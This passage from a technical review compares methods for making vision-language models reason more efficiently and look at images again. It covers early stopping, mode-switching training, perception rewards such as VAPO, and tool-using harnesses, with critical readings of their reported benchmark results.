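| Setting | Accuracy (%) | Steps written | Harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| K = 5 | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| K = 2 | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

With K = 2, the models wrote 70% fewer steps and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. That may be worthwhile for someone paying by the token, although the step counts leave out the computation needed to force an answer after every step.

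Shorter chains can have a higher harmful rate, which is the share of questions where the model had a correct answer and ended with a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that early stopping cuts off some chains before the model recovers a correct answer it had lost. The second chain is an example. In full, it loses the correct answer and recovers it, so it counts as verbose overthinking. If it is cut at step 4, it has a correct answer at step 2 and a wrong one at the end, so it counts as harmful.

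Lost recoveries can explain only part of the increase in the harmful rate. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of questions on which the model was right at some point. Cutting chains short can't raise this share, yet it goes from 76.6% without early stopping to 82.7% with K = 5 and 77.3% with K = 2. At K = 5 accuracy fell by 2.2 points, so cutting the same chains could raise the harmful rate by at most 2.2 points, but it rose by 8.3. New chains from the same models would hardly explain the gap, so the three harmful rates probably aren't comparable. The accuracy figures don't have this problem and are enough to show that the rule fails to rescue the lost answers.

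### Choosing whether to reason

A model can avoid writing a long chain if it decides at the start whether to reason. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that asking models to skip the reasoning on easy questions wasn't enough, because they kept writing full chains. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a model on worked answers after deleting the reasoning from a random half of them, which taught it that it could leave the reasoning out. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers with or without reasoning.

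On geometry problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that can skip its reasoning scored 61%, compared with 44% after ordinary GRPO, and its responses shrank from 1,069 tokens to 112. Much of the gain could come from extra training rather than from skipping. The model went through a fine-tuning stage that the ordinary version apparently lacked, and the explanations used in that stage came from a model that had seen the correct answers.

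DualMind-VLM makes a similar choice between two lengths of reasoning. To train it, Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*, used this procedure:

1. Sample eight answers to each training question from the backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Label the question "fast" if they average under 100 tokens and "slow" if they average over 200.
2. During GRPO, begin half of the sampled answers with the words for the labeled mode, "Short Thinking:" or "Long Thinking:". Let the model choose its own opening for the other half.
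3. Give 1 point for a correct answer, plus 1 point for using the labeled mode or 0.5 for using the other one.

The labels reflect how much the backbone tends to write, which may differ from how much reasoning the question needs. The fast mode still includes a brief explanation, usually under 50 tokens in total, so it doesn't skip the reasoning completely.

Caldarella and colleagues compared DualMind-VLM with VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages reflection. DualMind-VLM averaged 11.2 steps and VL-Rethinker averaged 23.4. Their accuracy was almost the same (66.3% and 66.6%), but DualMind-VLM had a lower harmful rate (8.6% versus 11.1%).

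DualMind-VLM was right at some point on 74.9% of questions, compared with 77.7% for VL-Rethinker, so it had slightly fewer correct answers to lose. The gap may exist because longer chains offer more chances to reach the right answer, including by luck. Of the questions each model had right at some point, DualMind-VLM lost the answer on 11% and VL-Rethinker on 14%. The two models share a backbone but were trained on different questions with different rewards, so the choice of mode may not explain the difference.

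For a cleaner comparison, Lin and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on DualMind-VLM's training questions. Averaged over four benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 64.1% with 324 tokens per response, and DualMind-VLM scored 64.6% with 212. Training with two modes therefore cut token use by about a third without lowering accuracy.

### What the choice contributes

Lin and colleagues also forced DualMind-VLM to use one mode throughout. These are the averages for two mathematics benchmarks and four others, which cover science and general images:

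| Mode | Mathematics: accuracy (%) | Tokens | Other benchmarks: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 49.8 | 174 | 80.4 | 49 |
| Model chooses | 52.9 | 315 | 81.2 | 98 |
| Always slow | 53.0 | 341 | 81.5 | 137 |

Always reasoning slowly was at least as accurate as the alternatives on all six benchmarks. If slow reasoning often turned right answers into wrong ones, it must have corrected at least as many wrong ones. Choosing between modes saved tokens but didn't raise accuracy.

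Outside mathematics, the model's choices were hardly better than random. Applying the slow mode to a random 56% of questions would have used the same 98 tokens and scored about 81.0%, only 0.1 points less than the model's choices. Good choices could have gained little, since the two modes' scores differed by just over a point, but these results give no evidence that the model could identify the questions that needed longer reasoning.

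Lin and colleagues also report that DualMind-VLM hallucinated less than five other reasoning models on HumbleBench, a test whose options always include "None of the above". DualMind-VLM scored 71.7% and ThinkLite scored 71.3%, although they call DualMind-VLM's lead clear. They didn't run the forced modes on this test, so it is uncertain whether shorter reasoning contributed to the result.

*Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, bases its labels on whether reasoning helps. For each training question, it samples several answers with reasoning and several without, and compares how often each kind is correct. The model gets a bonus for reasoning on that question if reasoning clearly does better, or for answering directly if direct answers are reliable and clearly do better. Otherwise, it gets no bonus for either. The method also penalizes the model for overusing one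 mode while the other is more accurate, because training can otherwise drift towards always or never reasoning.

They compared the result with models trained always to reason or never to reason. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model and category | Never reasons | Always reasons | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, mathematics | 43.4 | 71.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, general questions | 64.1 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
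| Qwen3-VL-8B, mathematics | 48.2 | 73.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general questions | 64.0 | 66.2 | 68.8 |

On general questions, the models that chose whether to reason did better than either alternative, which is the best evidence here that choosing can improve accuracy. In mathematics they lost almost five points, presumably because they skipped reasoning they needed. Overall, they scored 0.9 and 0.4 points higher than the models that always reasoned, while reasoning on 52% and 38% of questions. Differences this small could vary from one training run to another.

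### Choosing among answer formats

A visual question may need a careful description of the image but no further reasoning. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026) therefore trained a system called AVR to use three formats. In the full format, AVR describes the relevant parts of the image, reasons from the description and then answers. In the perception-only format, it answers straight after the description, and in the direct-answer format it gives only the answer.

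An initial test measured how often Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking answered correctly without its reasoning stage. The model described what was relevant in each image, then answered from that description with the image removed. It got 36.7% of 1,000 sampled questions right this way, compared with 32.1% when it had the image and answered directly.

Some of these answers will have been guesses, and a description written for a particular question can already contain the conclusion. The other 63.3% of questions don't necessarily need reasoning, since they include some that the model gets wrong however it answers.

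Training has two stages. The first teaches the formats with 11,000 examples. If a model can answer a question from the description alone, the example is perception-only. If it can answer directly, the example is a direct answer, and the remaining examples use the full format. The second stage is reinforcement learning on 44,000 questions with the reward

r = s × (F + D).

F is 1 + *f* for a correct answer and −*f* for a wrong one, where *f* is 0 for the full format, 0.3 for perception-only and 0.5 for a direct answer. D is a bonus for formats that are rare in the group of sampled answers, and it shrinks to zero by the end of training. The factor s is 1 for responses of up to 300 tokens and 300/*n* for a longer response of *n* tokens. Once D has gone, the rewards are:

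| Format | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 300 tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Full, 600 tokens | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perception-only | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Direct answer | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose the full format is right 90% of the time on some kind of question. At 300 tokens, its average reward is 0.9. A direct answer that is right with probability *p* has an average reward of 1.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 0.5, which is more than 0.9 if *p* is above 70%. If the full format needs 600 tokens, its average reward is 0.45, and a direct answer does better if *p* is above 47.5%. Training can therefore favor skipping the reasoning even when this lowers accuracy from 90% to 48%.

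D prevents a different problem. When Huang and colleagues removed it, their smallest model soon gave nothing but direct answers.

They put the token savings at 50–90%. For the 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy in percent was as follows, with average tokens in parentheses:

| Benchmark | Thinking model | Ordinary model | AVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 45.8 (1,724) | 37.9 (878) | 43.1 (489) |
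| MathVision | 40.3 (1,824) | 33.3 (836) | 39.2 (511) |
| MMMU | 58.3 (1,332) | 49.1 (833) | 59.8 (129) |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 81.3 (477) | 84.8 (45) | 85.6 (59) |
| TextVQA (text in scenes) | 77.5 (501) | 76.3 (52) | 80.3 (64) |

On OCRBench, AVR's lead over the ordinary model, which already scored 84.8%, is much smaller than its lead over the thinking model. AVR was also built from the ordinary model, so these results don't show what happens when a reasoning model learns to skip its reasoning.

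The thinking models' mathematics scores are suspiciously low. Huang and colleagues report 51.3% on MathVista for the 8-billion-parameter version, but Lin and colleagues measured 68.2% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Differences in testing or grading may explain the gap, but AVR might compare less well with a thinking model that performed normally.

In one example, the models were asked the color of the bags to the right of a man. The thinking model generated a long passage about which man and which bags were meant, then concluded that the bags must be red like the jackets. AVR correctly answered "Black". On OCRBench, AVR was less accurate with the full format (75.2%) than with the perception-only format (90.3%), which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that needless reasoning does harm. But AVR chooses the format itself and may choose the full one when the text is hard to read, which could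 also explain the gap.

### Adjusting length to difficulty

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* describes L2T, a version of Qwen2.5-VL that adjusts both the length and the form of its reasoning. It can generate words and special tokens that represent a processed view of the image, such as an enlarged detail.

A wrong answer earns nothing in L2T's final stage of training. A correct one in the required layout earns

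R = 0.9 + 0.1 × route score,

where the route score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the response uses the right mix of words and visual tokens. Labels based on the dataset and on keywords in the question determine what the right mix is.

How training treats length depends on the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that earn close to the full reward. If most answers to a question pass, training favors the shorter passing answers. If very few pass, it gives passing answers extra credit for being longer than failing ones. At pass rates in between, length has no effect. Since passing requires a high route score, a question that the model always answers correctly could still count as hard if the model keeps using the "wrong" form.

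Removing the length rule modestly lengthened the chains, from 207 to 235 tokens on perception tasks and from 416 to 470 on reasoning tasks, while average accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.7%. Removing the route score lengthened the chains more, to 293 and 547 tokens, and also left accuracy almost unchanged.

Training for longer, with more easy questions, shrank the reasoning chains to a fixed template of about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell by 12.2 points on reasoning tasks but only 2.6 on perception tasks. The written chain evidently did little for perception in this model, though the extra training may have caused some of the loss.

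The paper's analysis of failures suggests why changing the length has so little effect on perception. GPT-5.5 sorted 8,230 responses, of which these are the main groups:

| Outcome | Responses | Mean tokens | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on perception tasks | 2,370 | 201 | 198 |
| Correct on reasoning tasks | 2,203 | 360 | 260 |
| Perception failure | 1,758 | 242 | 216 |
| Missing knowledge | 517 | 430 | 281 |
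| Reasoning failure | 724 | 506 | 305 |

Perception failures made up 48% of all failures. They usually began early in the chain, and the chains containing them were only slightly longer than those that led to correct answers on perception tasks. Stopping sooner would not prevent most of these errors. In one case, the model misread the image at the start, wrote visual tokens to examine it again, and did not correct the mistake. In another, it wrote visual tokens for a question that depended on knowledge it didn't have.

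These failures also show a weakness in the length rule. A question can have a low pass rate because the model can't read the image. Longer reasoning is then unlikely to help, but training will still reward any long answer that happens to be right. The paper acknowledges that pass rate alone is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

### Whether the choice holds on unfamiliar questions

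The trained methods all use measurements on their training questions, such as the length of the backbone's answers or the success rate of each mode, to learn when to reason. The model has no such measurements for a new question, so it can only judge by how closely the question resembles ones it has seen. The parking question looks like simple recognition, so a model might answer it at once, although the answer depends on several judgments about size and depth. Or, because the question mentions a gap and a vehicle, the model might treat it as a geometry problem and start a long calculation.

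There is little direct evidence on which of these happens. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report an out-of-distribution test. Wang and colleagues designed two such tests. In one, they trained a model to count objects in one set of computer-generated scenes and tested it on another set. In the other, they trained a phone-navigation model on general tasks and tested it on shopping, Google apps and installing software. Both tests change the setting but keep the kind of task, so success wouldn't show that the choice carries over to a new kind of question.

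L2T was also tested on a larger change, to physics problems with figures. It averaged 13.5% on four test sets, compared with 10.9% for its backbone and 12.0% for FAST-7B, another model trained to vary the length of its reasoning. Most of L2T's lead came from two sets that, judging by their scores, appear to have 200 questions each. FAST-7B did slightly better on the other two. The paper reports accuracy for this test but not chain lengths or results for L2T without the length rule. The gain may therefore come from other parts of the training, and it is unknown whether L2T reasoned longer on the problems where that helped.

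Repeating Lin and colleagues' forced-mode comparison on kinds of questions absent from training would test whether the model's rule for choosing a mode carries over to them. If the model's own choices did no better than random ones that used the same amount of computation, the rule would not have carried over.

A rule that wrongly skips the reasoning could be costly, as Claude Opus 4.8's low score in Wick's search for a tilted bar suggests.

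## Remedies that make the model look at the image again

Shortening the reasoning can't help when the model has misread the picture from the start, so other remedies try to improve how it perceives the picture. Developers can reward accurate perception during training, give the model tools to crop, enlarge and measure the picture, or train it to break a question into smaller ones about what it sees. Simpler measures, such as replaying the image, prompting the model to look back or telling it to focus on the foreground, recovered at most about three points on average.

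### Rewarding perception during training

Tian and colleagues designed Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO) to counter visual forgetting. It works like GRPO, but it also tests what the model can still tell about the picture at various points in its chain of thought:

1. GPT-5 looks at each training picture, without the question, and writes 20 short claims about it, ten true and ten false.
2. The model in training writes several chains of thought for the question, each ending in an answer.
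3. The algorithm picks 20 random points in each chain, called anchors. At each anchor it takes the chain up to that point, adds one claim, and makes the model judge the claim with a yes or a no.
4. It averages the scores for these judgments into a perception reward, in which later anchors count for more.
5. If the final answer is correct, it adds a tenth of the perception reward to the usual reward.

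The algorithm runs the tests afterwards on copies of the text, so they don't interrupt the chain. GPT-5 doesn't receive the question, because the model could otherwise judge a claim from its own reasoning. People checked the claims for 250 training examples and found that about 98% depended on the picture and 97% had the right label.

Let *T* be the length of the chain, *a*ₖ the position of anchor *k*, and *s*ₖ the score there, which is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. The perception reward is

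R_perc = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ = exp(β*a*ₖ/*T*),

and the total reward for a correct answer is

R = R_acc + R_fmt + γR_perc.

R_acc rewards the answer and R_fmt rewards its format. The model gets no perception reward for a wrong answer, even if it describes the picture well. Tian and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and β to 1.5. This value of β makes an anchor at the end of the chain count about 4.5 times as much as one at the start.

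Here is how the reward would work for one chain about the parking question, with four anchors instead of 20:

| Point in the chain | Claim | Truth | Model's judgment | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The sedan on the left is silver | True | Yes | 1 | 1.35 |
| 40% | A cyclist is riding past the gap | False | No | 1 | 1.82 |
| 60% | The waiting vehicle is a hatchback | True | Yes | 1 | 2.46 |
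| 80% | The waiting vehicle is red | False | Yes | 0 | 3.32 |

R_perc is (1.35 + 1.82 + 2.46) / 8.95, or about 0.63. If the final answer is correct, the total reward is 1.063, excluding the format reward. If the model had missed the first claim instead of the last, R_perc would be 0.85 and the total 1.085.

GRPO can magnify that small difference because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group of answers. Suppose the model samples four correct answers, two with a reward of 1.085 and two with 1.063. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group. VAPO gives the first pair an advantage of +1 and the second pair −1, as strong a signal as the difference between right and wrong answers usually provides. If two of the four answers had been wrong, the two correct ones would have had almost equal advantages, +1.02 and +0.98. The perception reward therefore has most of its effect on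 questions that the model already answers correctly every time.

### What the perception reward changes

Tian and colleagues report average gains of 2 to 4 points over strong earlier models. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.1% on six mathematics and logic benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, while Vision-R1 scored 49.1% and 59.9%. Vision-R1 had different training data, so the comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same data is more useful. VAPO averaged 55.9% across all ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for GRPO, and training took only about half an hour longer than GRPO's 19 hours.

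In the comparison on the same data, VAPO improves scores by 5.0 points on the mathematics and logic benchmarks and by 3.5 on the general ones. This doesn't support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that VAPO helps most on tasks that depend heavily on the image.

The model's judgments of the claims improved far more than its answers. The backbone's accuracy on the claims had fallen to about 50% late in the chain, but after VAPO it was about 90% throughout. Some of this improvement must come from practice at judging claims, and Tian and colleagues don't give the scores of a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Even so, a gain of about 40 points in late perception raised answer accuracy by only four points, which suggests that forgetting the picture caused a fairly small share of the wrong answers.

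Several further experiments, each on 5,000 training examples, help to explain the gain:

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.0 |
| GRPO with the claims as extra training questions (five per image) | 49.3 |
| VAPO with five anchors | 51.0 |
| VAPO with claims that need little looking | 49.8 |
| VAPO with claims related to the question | 50.6 |
| VAPO with claims that the model wrote itself | 51.9 |
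| VAPO with GPT-5's claims | 52.5 |

The best control uses claims about the image that can be judged mostly from outside knowledge or logic, with little need to look. The model took the same tests and got the same kind of extra reward, but most of the gain disappeared. The benefit therefore depends on testing perception, and more frequent feedback explains little of it. GPT-5's knowledge isn't the main cause either, since claims the model wrote itself worked nearly as well. The trained model's chains averaged 284 tokens, compared with 291 for Vision-R1, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the result.

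It is less clear that VAPO works by preventing forgetting late in the chain. Some results support this explanation. When Tian and colleagues interrupted the reasoning, accuracy no longer fell late in the chain, and replaying the image brought no further gain. Giving all anchors equal weight also cut the improvement roughly in half. But increasing the number of anchors from one to 20 helped responses under 300 tokens slightly more (4.8 points) than longer ones (4.5 points), although longer chains should have more forgetting to prevent. And average accuracy was still 51.8% when all the anchors were in the first 60% of the chain. VAPO may instead make the model better at reading images throughout the chain.

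The claims also cover only part of what an unfamiliar question needs. GPT-5 had to write claims that anyone could easily check in the picture, such as the number on the back of a bus. It is much harder to check whether the gap is longer than the waiting vehicle, because that depends on depth. VAPO beat earlier models by 2.6 points on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial reasoning in everyday scenes, but Tian and colleagues didn't test it on questions like those in HSS.

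### Cropping, zooming and measuring

Strong commercial models can examine an image again without further training if they run inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its requests in a loop. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of the HSS tasks using two harnesses built mainly for programming, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In these harnesses, a model can write commands to crop a picture, enlarge it or extract frames from a video.

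| Harness and model | Accuracy without tools (%) | Accuracy with tools (%) | Reasoning tokens per task with tools | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 51.3 | 43,764 | 72 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2 | 57.7 | 42,237 | 57 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4 | 35.8 | 6,541 | 18 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4 | 59.3 | 2,040 | 14 |

The gains were 16.5 to 20.5 points in Claude Code and 4.9 to 7.5 in Codex. The 388 tasks seem representative, since each model's score without tools was within two points of its score on the full benchmark. We can't tell whether Claude Code is the better harness, because it ran only Anthropic's models and Codex ran only OpenAI's. The Claude models also used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as they did without tools.

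In one run, GPT-6 Astra used tools to answer a question that it got wrong without them. The question was what a man in a 20-minute film notices that makes him approach a couple. Without tools, the model saw at most 500 frames of the film, about one every 2.4 seconds, and answered that the woman was looking at him through opera glasses. In Codex, it first made an overview with one frame every ten seconds and found the right scene. It then took two frames per second from that scene, enlarged one, and saw that the woman had dropped her handkerchief, which was only a few pixels wide in the original frame.

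Tools can also lead to unnecessary work. Claude Opus 5 had to identify the winning team in a 30-second clip of a rugby match. Without tools it failed three times, partly because it assumed a kneeling player had lost. With tools, in Claude Code, it examined the players' celebrations and wrote a draft naming the right team at step 47. It then continued for more than 70 steps, including three failed attempts to read the scoreboard. These later steps improved its explanation but didn't change its answer.

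### Depth errors remain

Guo and colleagues labeled the failures with and without tools by cause. Across the four models, the total fell from 944 to 759:

| Cause | Failures without tools | Failures with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missing the decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudging size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misreading which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
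| Reading overlap in the picture as alignment in space | 102 | 101 |
| Misreading motion or the order of events | 83 | 52 |
| Misjudging a line of sight | 22 | 27 |

The number of depth errors hardly changed even though the tools repaired about 24 of them (24%), so roughly as many new ones must have appeared elsewhere. A crop enlarges the same flat view and adds no information about distance. The four runs that Guo and colleagues describe in detail used cropping, enlarging, resampling and measuring in pixels, but no tool that estimates depth.

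The results by subdomain fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 30.9 points on visual patterns, where the evidence is usually in the picture, but by only 4.8 points on reachability, or four more correct answers out of 84. Accuracy on affordance questions rose by 11.4 points, and errors about size and fit fell by almost a quarter, so tools can help with some questions like the parking one.

Exact measurement could still make the parking answer worse. In the earlier example, the waiting vehicle would fit in the gap but spans more pixels because it is closer to the camera. A model that counts the pixels precisely but doesn't account for depth will be more confident in the wrong answer.

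Something similar happened with a question about where a lightbulb hanging near a man's head would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" on all three attempts. In Claude Code, it enlarged the bulb and the man's head, calculated the bulb's center from pixel brightness, and drew a vertical line down the picture. The line crossed the man's head, so the model answered that the bulb would land on his head. It had considered that a bulb hanging behind him would miss, but dismissed this after misreading how the light fell on his face.

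Guo and colleagues describe harmful overthinking, in which a model starts with a correct reading and reasons its way to a wrong answer. The lightbulb run may be an example, but the correct answers came from separate attempts without tools. With tools, each model also failed between 28 and 33 tasks that it had solved without them. Some of these failures would probably occur on any second attempt, so their number is a poor measure of the harm tools cause.

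Failed runs in Claude Code were longer than successful ones. For Claude Opus 5, the median was 81 steps for failed runs and 67 for successful ones. Harder tasks could explain the extra length, as they could for long chains of thought.

### Solving more questions, but less reliably

The AI company Prime Intellect studied whether tools help a model solve new questions or only make it more reliable on questions it could already solve. According to 杨 (2026), in *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架*, a Chinese news report, the researchers tested four Qwen models, with 4 to 397 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 2,000 questions from *WorldBench*, a benchmark with a wide variety of images. They gave the models tools to crop, enlarge and measure the images.

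The study measured pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly in one attempt, and pass@8, the share it answers correctly at least once in eight attempts. Without tools, larger models had a higher pass@1 but about the same pass@8. With tools, the Qwen models' pass@8 rose clearly, while their pass@1 stayed the same or fell slightly. The researchers conclude that tools expand the range of questions models can solve, although models don't use them consistently.

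However, pass@8 can rise just because a model's answers vary more. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, so its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. If tools lead it to answer each question correctly half the time, pass@1 stays at 50% but pass@8 rises above 99%. The model can now sometimes answer the second question, but it has become unreliable on the first. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@8, just as they inflate the harmful overthinking rate. The Qwen results are therefore weak evidence that tools made these models more capable overall.

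The results for GPT-6 Luna are stronger because tools raised both pass@1 and pass@8 at medium effort and above. At the highest effort setting, pass@1 rose from 57.1% to 63.5% and pass@8 from 75.4% to 82.4%. With more effort, the model used the tools more often and in longer sequences. But the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 stayed at 18 to 19 points, so the tools didn't make the model more consistent.

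The study, *Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, builds on an idea from work on text. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that current models are poor at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They argue that a good harness divides an unfamiliar task so that each call to the model resembles something from its training. The parking question as a whole may be out of distribution, but finding the sedan and measuring its width in pixels are familiar tasks. The approach would still fail if a necessary part, such as judging depth, were unfamiliar.

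Tools can make a much larger difference when a task depends on many earlier images. *VISTA* (He, 2026) describes a harness that keeps the original of everything a model has seen and lets the model retrieve it while reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, the harness raised Claude Opus 5's efficiency score relative to people from 40.68 to the maximum of 100. The model completed all 25 public games with 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. This shows that the model could reason well about these games once it could retrieve the right images. The gains would probably be smaller for a question about a single photograph, which offers less to retrieve.

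### Breaking a question into smaller ones

A model can also direct its attention by generating questions about the picture and answering them. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to do this with GRPO. Amjith prompted the model to write and answer smaller questions before giving its final answer, but provided no examples. A response earned 1 point if it included at least one of these questions with its answer and the final answer was correct, and −1 otherwise.

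On 500 questions about everyday photographs from the A-OKVQA benchmark, the self-questioning model scored 52.2% and its backbone scored 46.8%. A model that Amjith trained on the same data to answer directly scored 51.6%. Self-questioning therefore accounted for only 0.6 points of the gain, or three questions, and reinforcement learning for the other 4.8 points.

The self-questioning model correctly answered 69 questions that the backbone got wrong, but missed 42 that the backbone got right. Amjith reports improvements of 50% on counting and 33% on identifying materials, and declines of 37.5% on colors, 16.7% on activities and 13.3% on spatial relations. It makes sense that counting benefits from intermediate steps and naming a color doesn't. But the percentages are simple fractions, such as one half, one third and three eighths, so each group may contain only a handful of questions. If the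 decline on spatial relations held up in a larger test, it would be a bad sign for questions about fit and reach.

The risk is clearer on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. The model trained on photographs scored 81.0% there when it had to ask itself questions, compared with 97.4% for the backbone. When Amjith had the same model answer directly, it scored 97.6%, so its perception was intact. A second model, trained on CLEVR itself, lost only 1.4 points by questioning itself. Self-questioning reduced accuracy much more when the pictures were unfamiliar, even though they were simple.

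The model often named the right thing when answering the smaller questions, then chose a different word in its final answer. Amjith counted a final answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer, so a correct synonym would fail. Some of these errors may therefore be harmful overthinking, and others may only be grading problems.

Self-questioning also doesn't guarantee that the model will look at the image again. If a user asks which sport a picture shows, the model might generate the question "What activity are the people doing?" and then "Which game is it?" Neither question directs it to a new detail, such as the shape of a racket.

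### New visual evidence or more computation

All these methods except VAPO give the model extra computation when it answers, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model got new information from the image. The effects of extra computation and new information are especially hard to separate when the model enlarges a crop. In the 1,024-pixel picture of the parking scene, the gap covers about fifteen patches. If the model crops the gap and enlarges it to the full width of the picture, the gap covers about 600. Enlarging adds no detail to the original pixels, but it gives the model far more visual tokens to represent the gap.

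The existing results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra gained 4.9 points in Codex while using about as many reasoning tokens as it did without tools, so writing more can't easily explain the gain. It also improved with more video frames at a fixed effort setting. On the other hand, Claude Opus 5 gained more from tools on still images (24.3 points) than on videos (15.8), even though Guo and colleagues normally supplied images at full resolution and reduced video frames to 768 pixels on the longer side. If missing detail had been the main problem, the gain should probably have been larger on videos.

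A simple check would be to run Claude Opus 5 without tools about 13 times on each task and take its most common answer. This would use roughly as many reasoning tokens as one run in Claude Code. If its accuracy rose from 31% to nearly 51%, the tools would have added little beyond computation.

Replacing what the tool returns would give a more precise answer. The model would make its usual requests, with the number of steps and reasoning tokens held equal, and researchers would compare these conditions:

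| What the tool returns | Extra computation | Another look | Enlarged detail from the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message without an image | Yes | No | No |
| The whole picture again | Yes | Yes | No |
| An enlarged crop from the wrong place | Yes | Yes | No |
| The crop that the model asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the message without an image worked as well as the requested crop, the gain would come from computation. If the whole picture worked as well, showing the image again would be enough, without a closer view. The crop from the wrong place would show whether extra visual tokens help even when they are irrelevant.

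Depth questions offer a rough version of this test, because cropping can't supply the missing information. The models did just as much extra work on those questions, but made almost the same number of depth errors. This suggests that the gains on other questions came from visual evidence, unless these models can't judge depth however much they compute.
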